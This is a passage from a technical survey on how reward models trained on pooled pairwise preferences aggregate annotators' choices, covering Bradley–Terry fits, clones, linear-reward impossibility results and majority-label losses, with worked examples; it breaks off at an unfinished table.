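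To turn this into an estimate, Echenique and colleagues derive a weight w(t) for each response time t. They code a choice of x as +1 and a choice of y as −1, multiply by w(t), and average over people. The expected result is the average utility gap, whatever the distribution of utilities in the population. The weights depend on b, which they estimate from the fastest responses because the shortest response times depend mainly on how far away the boundary is.

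They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of preference vectors fitted separately to each person. Estimates from pooled choices alone levelled off at a cosine similarity of about 0.993 to the target, an angle of six to seven degrees. Adding response times raised the similarity to about 0.998, an angle of three to four degrees. The improvement is small because pooling introduced little error in this population.

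Comparing two long chatbot responses also differs from choosing between two sums of money because much of the time is spent reading, and reading time varies with the text and the reader. Echenique and colleagues extend their method to allow for a fixed delay before the decision starts, but not one that differs from person to person. They also assume that everyone is equally cautious, with the same boundary b. If caution varies, their estimate of b approaches the boundary of the least cautious people, and the weights are wrong for everyone else. Grouping annotators by task or interface could reduce this error. Annotators who knew that speed counted could also exaggerate their preferences by answering quickly.

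Using repeated questions or response times to measure utility gaps assumes that each person has a definite gap to measure, which Flanigan and Si (2026) dispute in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Someone who must choose between saving their mother and saving 1,000 strangers may give inconsistent answers, as may someone choosing between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. The Bradley–Terry model treats both people as nearly indifferent, though the first is torn between two things that matter enormously to them. If that person also hesitates, their slow response will be misread as near-indifference too.

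Flanigan and Si add that some of people's priorities concern patterns of decisions, such as whether harms fall disproportionately on one group, and they prove that answers about individual cases can fail to reveal these priorities at all. For conflicts within a single case, they suggest letting people report that they are undecided. In their simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's preferences.

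## How the choice of compared pairs changes the ranking

An alternative's average win rate depends on its opponents, so the fitted ranking can change when annotators compare different pairs, even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose twenty people always choose according to these rankings:

- Seven put a over b over c.
- Five put b over a over c.
- Three put b over c over a.
- Five put c over a over b.

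Then a beats b and c 60% of the time each, and b beats c 75% of the time, so the majority ranking is a, b, c. In the next table, only the number of comparisons for each pair changes.

| a against b | a against c | b against c | r(b) − r(a) | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | −0.07 | a, b, c |
| 100 | 100 | 150 | −0.03 | a, b, c |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 | a and b tied, then c |
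| 100 | 100 | 400 | 0.05 | b, a, c |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | −0.41 | a, b, c |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.69 | b, a, c |

Direct and indirect comparisons of a and b conflict. Direct comparisons put a ahead by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Comparisons with c put a ahead of c by 0.41 and b ahead of c by ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10, which implies that b is ahead of a by 0.69. The fitted difference between a and b lies between these two estimates, at a point that depends on how many times each pair was compared.

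### The condition for any set of counts

Let m(x, z) be the number of times annotators compare x with z. As in the earlier proof, each of these comparisons changes the log-likelihood at an average rate of P(x, z) − σ(r(x) − r(z)) as r(x) rises. At the best fit, the total must be zero for every x:

Σ m(x, z) · [P(x, z) − σ(r(x) − r(z))] = 0,

where the sum runs over the opponents of x. Dividing by the total number of comparisons involving x shows that its predicted win rate still matches its observed one. But both are now averages over x's own opponents. The function that links a score to a win rate becomes

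f_x(t) = Σ q_x(z) · σ(t − r(z)),

where q_x(z) is the share of x's comparisons that are against z. The Borda ordering followed because every alternative had the same function f. Here each has its own, so a higher win rate no longer implies a higher score.

In the second row of the table, for example, b wins 61% of its comparisons and a wins 60%, but a has the higher score because b faced the weak opponent c more often.

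The Borda ordering still holds when a developer draws the two alternatives independently, as the earlier proof assumed. If w(x) is the chance of drawing x, the fit ranks alternatives by the weighted average win rate, Σ w(z) · P(x, z). In the example, a's lead over b by this measure is

0.10 · (w(a) + w(b)) − 0.15 · w(c),

which is negative whenever c makes up more than 40% of the draws.

### When the design affects only precision

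This doesn't happen if the Bradley–Terry model is true. With the true utilities as scores, P(x, z) − σ(r(x) − r(z)) is zero for every pair, so the condition holds regardless of how often each pair is compared. The choice of pairs then affects how quickly the estimates converge, but not what they converge to.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, measure the effect of the choice of compared pairs by treating the comparisons as an electrical network. Each comparison is a wire between two alternatives, and the error in the estimated utility gap between two alternatives depends largely on the resistance between them. Repeated direct comparisons act as parallel wires, which lower the resistance. A route through a third alternative has the combined resistance of its two steps.

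For three evenly matched alternatives, 100 direct comparisons of a and b give a standard error of 0.20 for their gap. Using 100 comparisons of each against c instead gives a standard error of 0.28, and using all 300 comparisons gives 0.16. Combining the direct and indirect comparisons improves the estimate because both measure the same gap. In the population of twenty people, they give different estimates, and more data would only make the difference clearer.

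For a fixed set of alternatives, the fit recovers the true utilities if the comparisons connect all the alternatives and the number of comparisons for each compared pair grows without limit. Han and colleagues also let the number of alternatives, n, grow, with each pair entering the dataset independently. If the true utilities stay within a bounded range, the fit still recovers them when the smallest chance of inclusion, multiplied by n, grows faster than (log n)², even if some pairs are far more common than others.

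Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on synthetic Bradley–Terry data while varying which responses tended to appear as losers. When the losers were mostly very low-scoring or very high-scoring responses, the comparisons connected the responses poorly and the learned rankings were less accurate. Better connectivity didn't guarantee accuracy, because some responses' true scores were too close to tell apart reliably.

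### When pooled choices fit the model exactly

Pooled choices fit the Bradley–Terry model if and only if the odds in every pair are the ratio of the two alternatives' strengths. The odds of a over c must then equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. The twenty people's choices violate this, because the product is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, while the odds of a over c are only 1.5.

The condition covers only pairs that annotators compare. In the last two rows of the table, one pair is missing, so there is no loop and the scores match every observed win rate exactly. One fit ranks a first and the other ranks b first. A reward model can therefore match every win rate in its training data and still contradict the majority on a pair that annotators never compared.

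Pukdee and colleagues give a second way to recognise an exact fit, based on how the recorded winners and losers arise. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the dataset's winning responses follow a distribution p₊ and its losing responses follow p₋, and that the two are independent. The odds of x over y are then

[p₊(x) · p₋(y)] / [p₊(y) · p₋(x)],

which is a ratio of strengths p₊(x)/p₋(x). The score is the logarithm of this strength. Conversely, for any win rates with an exact representation, there is a dataset with independent winners and losers that has the same win rates.

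This independence is plausible when winners and losers come from separate sources. It fails when someone creates the winning response by editing the losing one. A developer can also impose independence by always taking the winner from a strong language model and the loser from a weak one. The score then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to write a response, regardless of what annotators think of it. An exact fit is therefore not evidence that annotators share one utility function, or that the scores equal their average utility.

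When no exact representation exists, the fit recovers the closest Bradley–Terry win rates under the weighted divergence described earlier. With three alternatives, the first-order condition requires the error in each pair's predicted win rate, multiplied by that pair's number of comparisons, to have the same size for all three pairs, so pairs compared less often have larger errors. With equal counts, the model is wrong by 8.3 percentage points on every pair. With 400 comparisons of b and c and 100 of each other pair, it is wrong by 2.8 points on b against c and by 11.2 on the other two, which is enough to reverse the ranking of a and b.

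More data does not remove these errors. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by altering synthetic win rates so that they no longer fitted the model but kept the same best-fitting scores. As the dataset grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores approached those best-fitting scores, but the average error in predicted win rates fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points. For data that did fit the model, the error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

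### Adding a copy

Equal counts for every pair are not a neutral choice either, because the result depends on which alternatives are in the set. Add c′, a copy of c that ties with it and has the same win rates against a and b. The sums of each alternative's win rates against its opponents are:

| | a | b | c | c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.65 | – |
| With the copy | 1.80 | 1.90 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

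Adding the copy of c moves a out of first place and puts b there, with fitted scores of 0 for a, about 0.11 for b and −0.68 for both versions of c. The pairwise majorities among a, b and c have not changed, and a still beats every other alternative 60% of the time.

Adding a copy of z changes x's lead over y in these sums by P(x, z) − P(y, z). A copy of c therefore reduces a's lead over b by 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15, which is more than the original lead of 0.05 and so puts b ahead. As the number of copies grows, b's lead in the fitted scores approaches 0.69, the value it would have if nobody compared a with b.

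A copy of b would have the opposite effect, adding 0.60 to a's total but only 0.50 to b's, because b ties with its own copy. Someone who wanted b to rank first and could submit responses for comparison would therefore do better to submit copies of c than copies of b. This manipulation doesn't require anyone to lie about their preferences.

### Why language models produce near-duplicates

Clones, or near-duplicates, are rare in political elections but common among responses sampled from a language model. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's outputs for a given prompt often cluster around a few answers and styles. The same answer can appear many times with different wording, order or length. The number of versions of each answer in a dataset depends on how the developer sampled and filtered responses, and on what people want.

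Suppose a model gives answer c half the time, and a and b a quarter of the time each. If a developer draws pairs from the model independently, c exceeds the 40% threshold and the fit puts b first. Training on these scores makes c less common. If c falls to 30% and the developer collects new comparisons from the updated model, the fit puts a first, although the annotators' preferences have not changed.

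Removing exact copies is easy, but removing near-duplicates requires a cutoff for how similar two responses must be to count as the same. A response just outside the cutoff would still count as a separate opponent.

### A requirement for clones

Voting theorists have a similar concern about elections. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed independence of clones, which *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) explains in terms of the spoiler effect. Two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. The requirement is that removing one clone should not change the result, except that the remaining clone should win if the removed one would have won. The Borda rule fails this requirement. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, satisfies it, as do Ranked Pairs and Schulze, which use the margins of pairwise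 majorities.

A rule that passes the test for perfect clones can still be unstable when candidates are near-clones. Delemazure proves that, with four or more candidates, a near-clone can change the result under each of the three rules, however close it is to being a perfect clone. But in data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating judges and small deliberative groups, removing a near-clone was less likely to change the winner the closer the pair was to being perfect clones.

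Procaccia and colleagues adapt the idea to reward models. Each response has a vector of features, and a clone is a new response whose vector is very close to an existing one. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for a clone that is close enough,

- the clone and the original receive nearly the same score, and
- the scores of all the existing responses barely change.

The definition assumes that the data match the population's true win rates, because otherwise a clone can add useful information. It is stricter than the voting version because it restricts changes to every score, not just to the winner.

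They prove that the standard fit fails this requirement, using three types of annotator and an exact copy of one alternative. Majorities in that population prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, so the effect might have required a cycle. The example with twenty people shows that it can also occur when majority preferences form a ranking.

### Weighting responses by their uniqueness

To fix this, Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to responses in crowded regions. The developer chooses a reference space that represents all possible responses. A response's weight is the share of this space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Their method then multiplies each pair's term in the likelihood by the weights of both responses, and multiplies the penalty on each response's squared score by that response's weight.

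For example, if the reference space is a unit square with responses at three of its corners, the two diagonally opposite responses each have a weight of 37.5%, and the one between them has 25%. Adding a clone a tenth of a unit from one of the 37.5% corners, along the edge leading to the empty corner, gives the clone and its original a combined weight of 42%. Their combined weight returns to 37.5% as the clone moves closer to the original. The other two weights barely change.

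The weighted fit ranks responses by their weighted average win rate. If a, b and c start with equal weights, c and its copy share a third of the total weight. The weighted averages are then 56.7% for a and 55% for b, the same as without the copy, so a stays first.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's utilities for any two responses differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the responses. Nearby responses then have similar win rates, so it matters little how their combined weight is split between them.

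The researchers also tested the method on responses to the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini generated the responses and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they valued food, art and romance. With the standard fit, adding clones to the original dataset changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted fit, the rewards for all three topics stayed roughly the same. The test doesn't show how often clones change rankings in practice, because the researchers designed both the annotators and the clones. Each response also appeared in only one comparison, whereas the theorem assumes plenty of data for every pair. The researchers suggest grouping similar responses to obtain more comparisons per group.

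### What the weights depend on

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that two nearly identical responses can receive very different weights. In the square, the clone has a weight of 39.5% and its original only 2.5%. If they were at exactly the same point, each would have 18.75%, but moving the clone very slightly along the edge would give it almost all of their combined weight. The imbalance is harmless with unlimited data, because the two responses have nearly the same win rates. With limited data, the weighting almost discards the comparisons that involve the original.

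One proposed method uses weights that change gradually, are almost equal for near-duplicates, and stay nearly the same for distant items when someone adds a clone. It constructs such weights for Euclidean space, but the developer still has to supply a measure of distance.

That choice is hard to make for text. Adding "not" to a medical instruction may barely change its feature vector but reverse annotators' opinion of it, which would break the assumption behind the guarantee. Two paraphrases may also be far apart if the features mostly capture style. Halpern and colleagues note that robustness holds only relative to the chosen features, distance and reference space.

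The reference space affects the ranking even when there are no clones. Procaccia and colleagues interpret the weighted fit as approximating the standard fit that would result if annotators compared responses from the whole space, with each missing response represented by its nearest neighbour in the dataset. Their Paris test used a high-dimensional cube, much of which may not correspond to anything a person or model would write. In the example of twenty people, b would rank first if the region around c covered more than 40% of the space.

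With equal weights and no clones, the weighted fit is the same as the standard fit, so it can still contradict a majority. In the earlier colour example, it would still rank red above blue.

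## Reward models that score alternatives through shared features

A neural reward model has no separate score to adjust for each response. It computes scores from features of the responses, so raising one score moves others too. The simplest case is the weighted sum of features used earlier,

r(x) = θ·φ(x),

where φ(x) is the feature vector of x and θ is the vector of weights. Ge and colleagues use this linear reward as a model of RLHF, with the network's learned representation held fixed as φ.

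Sharing weights lets a reward model score responses that no annotator has seen. But unlike a model that fits a separate score for each response, a model with shared weights can't produce some rankings, and it can rank y above x even when every annotator prefers x.

### Rankings that no weights can produce

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give a minimal example in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. Three responses have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. With a positive weight, a linear reward ranks them 2, 1, 0, and with a negative weight it ranks them 0, 1, 2. The other four rankings are impossible, so the middle response can never come first. If the feature is length, a linear reward cannot favour medium-length answers.

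Adding features can let a reward model produce more rankings. It can produce every ranking if the alternatives outnumber the features by at most one and their feature vectors are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on). Four responses to one prompt easily meet this condition with hundreds of features. But a reward model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the number of alternatives has to include all the responses in the dataset.

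A Condorcet winner can be an alternative that no linear reward ranks first. In an example from Ge and colleagues, responses d, e and f each have the value 1 on a different one of three features and 0 on the other two. Responses −d, −e and −f have −1 instead of 1. A seventh response, m, has 1/4 on every feature. Suppose three annotators have the preference vectors (1, 0.2, 0.1), (0.2, 1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 1). Each ranks a different one of d, e and f first, and all three rank m second. So m beats each of d, e and f by 2–1 and each of −d, −e and −f by 3–0, making it the Condorcet winner.

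Yet m's score is a quarter of the sum of the three weights, so it is at most three quarters of the largest absolute value among them. One of the other six responses always scores exactly that largest absolute value, so it outranks m unless all the weights are zero.

This matters to someone who wants to follow majorities, but not to someone who wants to rank alternatives by average utility, which the average preference vector still represents exactly. Here that vector is about (0.47, 0.43, 0.40), and it ranks m fourth.

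### When the right ranking is available and the fit misses it

The main theorem of Ge and colleagues concerns a different failure, in which suitable weights exist and the fit doesn't choose them. They consider methods that choose θ to minimise the total of ℓ(r(loser) − r(winner)) over all choices, for some loss function ℓ. The theorem requires two things of ℓ:

- It takes a lower value somewhere than it does at 0, so that giving every alternative the same score is not automatically optimal.
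- It is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex.

The Bradley–Terry loss log(1 + e^t), the hinge loss and the exponential loss all meet these conditions. For any loss that does, there are alternatives and annotators for which the fit violates both pairwise majority consistency and Pareto optimality, which requires the output to rank x above y if every annotator prefers x to y.

The conditions otherwise favour the fit. Every annotator supplies a complete ranking without mistakes, all pairs have equal counts, and each annotator's ranking comes from a linear reward. A linear reward can also produce the majority ranking.

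### A unanimous preference with the wrong sign

The construction starts from three alternatives with two features each, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), and adds a near-copy of each. The copies are a′ = (2 − ε, 1), b′ = (1 − ε, 1) and c′ = (−ε, δε), where ε is a small positive number and δ is some positive number.

The following version uses ε = 0.01 and δ = 2. The preference vector is (1, 1) for 60% of annotators and (−1, 0) for the other 40%.

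| | Features | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Fitted linear score | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.54 | 60% |
| a′ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.54 | 56% |
| b | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.28 | 52% |
| b′ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.28 | 48% |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 | 52% |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32% |

Everyone prefers c′ to c, but the linear fit ranks c above c′. The majority ranking is the one held by the 60%: a, a′, b, b′, c′, c. The weights (1, 1) would produce this ranking, so the fit also violates pairwise majority consistency.

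The error arises because a comparison between near-identical alternatives has little influence on the weights. Each pair pulls θ in the direction of its feature difference, in proportion to the size of that difference and to the gap between observed and predicted win rates. For c′ and c, the feature difference is (−0.01, 0.02), so even a unanimous result barely affects θ. Pairs with large differences, such as a and c, almost entirely determine θ.

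Those pairs all have 60–40 results in favour of a over b, a over c and b over c, so the best-fitting scores for a, b and c are evenly spaced, at about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. The first feature is also evenly spaced, with values 2, 1 and 0, so it can explain these results alone, and the fit gives the second feature a weight of exactly zero before the copies move apart from the originals. Once they have moved apart, θ is about (0.26, 0.02). The fitted score therefore depends mostly on the first feature, of which c′ has slightly less than c, and very little on the second feature, which is why the 60% prefer c′.

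The general proof works the same way. When ε is zero, the loss for six alternatives is four times the loss for a, b and c plus a constant, so the best weights are the same. Ge and colleagues choose δ small enough that those weights put c strictly above c′ whenever the two differ. The best weights change continuously with ε, so the error persists for small positive values of ε. Nasipuri and colleagues note that one vector in the printed proof is wrong. With δ below 1, annotators with the vector (1, 1) would prefer c to c′. Giving them (1, 2/δ) instead restores the ranking the proof needs.

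In the 60/40 example, the error disappears once ε exceeds about 0.04, because the unanimous comparison then affects the fit enough to correct it. The theorem can still apply to important differences, because two responses can be close in feature space and far apart in value, like the medical instructions that differ by one "not". If the 60% had the vector (1, 100), their rankings and the fit would stay the same, but they would value c′ almost 2 above c, which is twice the gap between a and b.

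The error can also affect which alternative ranks first. Moving a′ instead of c′ by (−0.01, 0.02) from its original makes everyone prefer a′ to a, but the fit still ranks a first.

### Why free scores respect unanimity

If each alternative has its own free score and every pair is compared equally often, the fitted model cannot score y above x when every annotator ranks x above y. Anyone who prefers y to some third alternative z also prefers x to z, so x beats every z at least as often as y does. Since x also always beats y, its average win rate is higher, and therefore so is its fitted score.

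The last column of the table gives the order that free scores would produce for the same annotators. It puts c′ well above c. It also puts c′ above b′, although 60% of annotators prefer b′, so free scores still violate pairwise majority consistency here.

Average utility also respects unanimity, but the linear fit does not. A linear reward agrees with every unanimous preference, over all possible feature differences, only if its weight vector is a sum of the annotators' vectors with no negative coefficients. Otherwise, the reward would penalise some change in features that every annotator would welcome. The average vector, (0.2, 0.6), is such a sum. The fitted vector, (0.26, 0.02), is not, because producing it from (1, 1) and (−1, 0) requires a negative coefficient for the second group.

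A linear fit preserves any preference that all annotators share when feature differences are normally distributed, because the earlier reweighting formula then gives every annotator's vector a positive weight. Nasipuri and colleagues report a related 2026 result by Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy, in which unanimity holds when comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly, though pairwise majority consistency can still fail.

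### More data makes the violation more certain

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated the same six alternatives and two groups, with noisy choices in place of exact rankings. The simulations used 5 to 2,000 comparisons per pair, with thirty random seeds at each size. The share of seeds in which the linear Bradley–Terry fit violated each requirement rose as the data grew, reaching 100% at 2,000 comparisons per pair. With small samples, the fit sometimes gave the right order by luck.

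Rawat also ran the alternative rule that Ge and colleagues propose. It never violated the unanimous preference, and with 100 or more comparisons per pair it always returned the majority ranking. At this noise level a beats a′ only about 52% of the time, so 100 comparisons often give the wrong majority for that pair. Shared features helped because a, a′, b and b′ lie on a line in feature space, and any linear reward that puts a above b must also put a above a′.

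Both methods ranked a first, which gives the 40% a utility of −2, the lowest they get from any of the six alternatives. Respecting unanimity and majorities did not help the worse-off group, and neither requirement is about helping it. Alternative a also has the highest average utility, at 1.0 compared with 0.8 for b. Protecting the minority would require a different target, such as maximising the lowest group utility, which would select c′.

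The test favored the alternative rule in one respect, because Rawat's implementation enforced the unanimity requirement directly. The rule therefore met the requirement even with five comparisons per pair. A developer with only the recorded choices would have had to infer that all annotators agreed. The choices between c and c′ are far from unanimous, since an annotator who values c′ by 0.01 more than c picks it about 62% of the time in this simulation.

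### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

A natural first repair is to use only the direction of each pairwise majority. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that does this violates Pareto optimality for some population.

Their proof extends the example with m to four features and five annotators. The compromise, with 1/5 on each feature, beats each of the eight other alternatives by a majority, but no linear reward can rank it first, so any rule must rank some other alternative above it. Whichever alternative that is, there is a population with the same majorities in which all five annotators prefer the compromise to it. A rule that uses only the majorities can't distinguish these populations.

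Minimising the number of contradicted choices, as the Kemeny rule does, doesn't solve the problem either. The rule's linear version satisfies pairwise majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues give an example with twenty alternatives in which it reverses a unanimous preference.

Their own rule therefore uses unanimity as a separate input. It builds a ranking from the top down:

1. Record which alternative wins each pairwise majority, and which preferences are unanimous.
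2. Give each alternative a Copeland score, the number of majorities it wins.
3. For first place, try the alternatives in descending order of score. For each, check whether some θ ranks it first while respecting every unanimous preference. The first alternative to pass takes the place.
4. Fill each later place in the same way, keeping the places already filled.

Each check is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently, and the number of checks grows at most with the square of the number of alternatives.

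In the example with seven responses, m has the highest Copeland score, 6, but fails the check for first place. Response d has the next highest score, 5, and passes because the first annotator's vector ranks it first. The rule then gives second place to m, and the remaining places follow the Copeland order. The result is d, m, e, f, −f, −e, −d, which is the first annotator's ranking.

Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency (when a linear reward can produce the majority ranking). It also puts an alternative first if most annotators do, and never demotes a winner because someone ranked it higher. One drawback is that merging datasets can reverse the order of two alternatives even when each dataset alone gives the same order. In their example with seven alternatives, a group of five annotators and a group of three each produce a ranking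 with a first and b second, but pooling all eight puts b above a.

The rule works only if at least one linear reward respects every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that each annotator's ranking comes from a linear reward, an assumption that is hard to check without complete rankings. The rule also determines only the order of the alternatives. Many weight vectors produce the same order with very different score gaps, and RLHF depends on those gaps, so a developer would still have to decide how large they should be.

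### Allowing small departures from linearity

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about annotators. They give each alternative a small correction, called slack, in addition to its linear score:

r(x) = θ·φ(x) + s(x).

With enough slack, any ranking is possible. Their first algorithm looks for the least:

1. List every pairwise majority, including the unanimous ones.
2. If the majorities contain a cycle, order the alternatives by how many majorities they lose, fewest first, and drop each majority that contradicts this order. This never drops a unanimous preference or demotes a Condorcet winner.
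3. Require the winner of each remaining pair to score at least a fixed margin η more than the loser, with every weight between −1 and 1.
4. Minimise the total absolute slack subject to these requirements.

Step 4 is a single linear program that always has a solution. The resulting scores satisfy Pareto optimality, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency for the alternatives in the dataset.

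A new response has no slack, however, so its score comes only from the linear part. Minimising total slack does not guarantee that this part is good. Suppose four alternatives have the single feature values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the required ranking, from best to worst, is −1, −2, 60, −3. Minimising slack gives a negative weight, which gets four of the six pairs wrong. A positive weight gets only two wrong, but it needs more slack because both errors involve the alternative at 60 and so require correcting large differences.

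The second algorithm therefore adds a penalty whenever the linear part alone falls short of the margin. The penalty is proportional to the shortfall, and a parameter λ sets its importance relative to slack.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that uses a language model to draft statements on political questions. In each of its 2,710 small elections, five people ranked four statements. The researchers sampled 500 elections, which gave 2,000 statements, and represented each one by 768 features from a pretrained text encoder. They then counted how many of the required pairs the linear part reversed:

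| | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry fit | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Least slack plus penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The first row is evidence that linear fits reverse unanimous preferences on real responses as well as in constructed examples, although agreement among five people is a weak form of unanimity. The improvement is harder to interpret because the algorithms were trained to get these pairs right, whereas the Bradley–Terry fit was trained to predict individual choices. With 768 weights, a method can fit many training pairs without learning anything that applies to new statements.

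The remaining violations cannot always be removed. The algorithms use only the direction of each majority, so the impossibility result of Ge and colleagues applies to the algorithms' linear part. For some populations, that part will reverse a unanimous preference.

### Richer representations

If too few features cause these errors, a developer might add more. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study what this does to the fit. They allow any function of the features as the score, so the only restriction is that responses with identical features get identical scores. They then compare the reward model's loss with the loss of a model that knows every true win rate, and prove that the excess is the sum of two parts:

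- The embedding loss measures what the model loses by treating different responses as the same. It is the average divergence between the true win rates and those obtained by averaging over responses with identical features.
- The agreement cost measures how far those averaged win rates are from anything that a single set of scores could predict.

Three responses can form a cycle in which each beats the next two thirds of the time. If the features distinguish all three, the best scores are equal, every prediction is 50%, and the excess loss is about 0.057 per comparison between different responses, all of it agreement cost. If the features are the same for all three, the predictions and the excess loss are unchanged, but all of the excess loss is embedding loss. The agreement cost is then zero, even though the preferences are still cyclic.

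Dong and colleagues prove a trade-off between lower bounds on the embedding loss and the agreement cost. If each richer representation keeps every distinction made by the previous one, adding features can only lower the first bound and raise the second. The second bound is based on how often three responses form a cycle. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot responses, the embedding loss itself fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions grew.

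Dong and colleagues found that total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, and they conclude that such a number can be best. But the lowest achievable total cannot rise when a finer representation still allows every reward that the coarser one did. If the measured total rises in that case, the cause must be how the scores were fitted or estimated. The decomposition does show that better features can remove the embedding loss but not the conflict between pooled choices and a single utility function.

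They also examine repeated rounds in which a developer retrains the representation and reward, then shifts the response distribution towards high scores. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next, and the process settles only when all remaining responses have the same score. This last result depends on each round starting from the previous round's distribution, so it does not describe ordinary RLHF with a penalty for drifting from one fixed starting model.

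### Large neural reward models

Ge and colleagues' theorem applies most directly when a developer freezes a language model's representation and trains only a linear final layer. Nasipuri and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy extended both failure results to rewards that are bounded-degree polynomials in the features, so making the reward modestly nonlinear is not enough to avoid these failures.

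Training the whole network adjusts the features as well as θ. In the six-alternative example, the comparison between c′ and c has little influence on θ because their features are so close. That closeness does not reduce the comparison's influence on the features themselves, so training can separate them until the fit orders c′ and c correctly. A network flexible enough to give every response its own score would behave like the free fit. It would respect unanimity when counts are equal, but would still follow average win rates rather than majorities.

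Actual reward models fall somewhere between a fixed linear layer and free scores, and these results don't establish where. The theorems prove that bad cases exist for restricted classes of rewards, but they don't establish how often a fully trained network reverses unanimous preferences. Most real datasets also contain only one choice per pair, which can't reveal whether a preference is unanimous. To measure how often reversals happen, many annotators would have to judge the same pairs of new responses, including pairs that differ by only a few decisive words.

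## Training losses that make the fit follow majorities

To make a reward model follow majorities instead of average win rates, a developer can replace all the choices on each pair with one label for the majority's choice, then fit as usual. Alternatively, the developer can keep the individual choices and use a loss that counts only how many of them the scores contradict.

### Majority labels

Xiao and colleagues propose the first method, called Copeland RLHF. Each pair contributes one term to the loss, log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the majority winner's score minus the loser's. A 51% majority and a 99% majority therefore contribute the same term. Xiao and colleagues prove that the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks alternatives by the number of pairwise majorities they win.

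The proof is the same as for average win rates, except that majority labels replace individual choices. At the best fit, the predicted number of wins for x equals W(x), the number of majority comparisons x wins. Every alternative faces every other alternative once, so alternatives with a larger W(x) get higher scores.

A Condorcet winner among n alternatives has n − 1 wins and every other alternative has at most n − 2, so the Condorcet winner comes first. If the majorities form a ranking, the alternatives have n − 1, n − 2, ..., 0 wins in that order. The fit also preserves unanimous preferences if annotators have complete rankings, for the same reason as the ordinary fit with free scores and equal counts.

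These guarantees require that each response's score can be set independently. Xiao and colleagues note that with linear rewards, the loss still returns the majority ranking when a linear reward can produce it. But the loss can also reverse a unanimous preference, as can every linear rule that uses only which response the majority prefers in each pair.

### Keeping the scores finite

The proof has a gap in the most important case, when a is a Condorcet winner. Then a wins all n − 1 of its labels, but no finite score predicts n − 1 wins. By Ford's condition, the fit then has no finite solution. For example, if the labels are a over b, a over c and b over c, and the scores are 2t, t and 0, the loss approaches zero as t grows.

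Subtracting a small quadratic penalty, (μ/2)·Σ r(x)² with small μ > 0, from the log-likelihood gives a unique finite fit. As with average win rates, the penalty doesn't change the order, which still follows W(x).

The penalty does decide how far apart the scores are. For the three labels above, the fitted scores are evenly spaced, with these gaps:

| μ | Gap between neighbours | Factor on the odds of a against b in RLHF (k = 1) |
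|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 3.39 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 190 |

The gaps between fitted utilities don't depend on the size of the annotators' majorities. A 60% majority for a over b and a 91% majority for b over c produce equal gaps. If a developer weakens the penalty, the language model favours a more strongly, without any new evidence. In a neural network, weight decay or early stopping has a similar effect to the penalty.

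If some pairs have no label, alternatives have different sets of opponents and the Copeland argument fails. But if the labels contain no cycle, a fit with a small enough penalty still orders every labeled pair correctly. A pair's loss is below log 2 if the fit orders it correctly and at least log 2 if the fit ties or reverses it. Widely spaced scores in the right order bring the total loss close to zero, so a fit with a small enough penalty has a total loss below log 2 and cannot tie or reverse any labeled pair.

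### When each pair has only one label

Xiao and colleagues also argue that ordinary training has these properties in practice. Paying two people to label each comparison doubles the cost, so most comparisons have one label. They assume that exactly one person labels every pair of responses to a prompt. Each recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, the standard loss is identical to the majority-label loss, and the fit puts a Condorcet winner first if the labels contain one. They offer this to explain why RLHF works well despite violating the requirements in general.

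The theorem is correct, but its "majority" is one person's answer. To see what it implies about the population, take the example in which a beats b and c 60% of the time each and b beats c 91% of the time. Suppose a developer collects the same odd number of labels for each pair, from different annotators who answer independently, and fits the majority labels:

| Labels per pair | a first | b first | Three-way tie (cycle) |
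|---|---|---|---|
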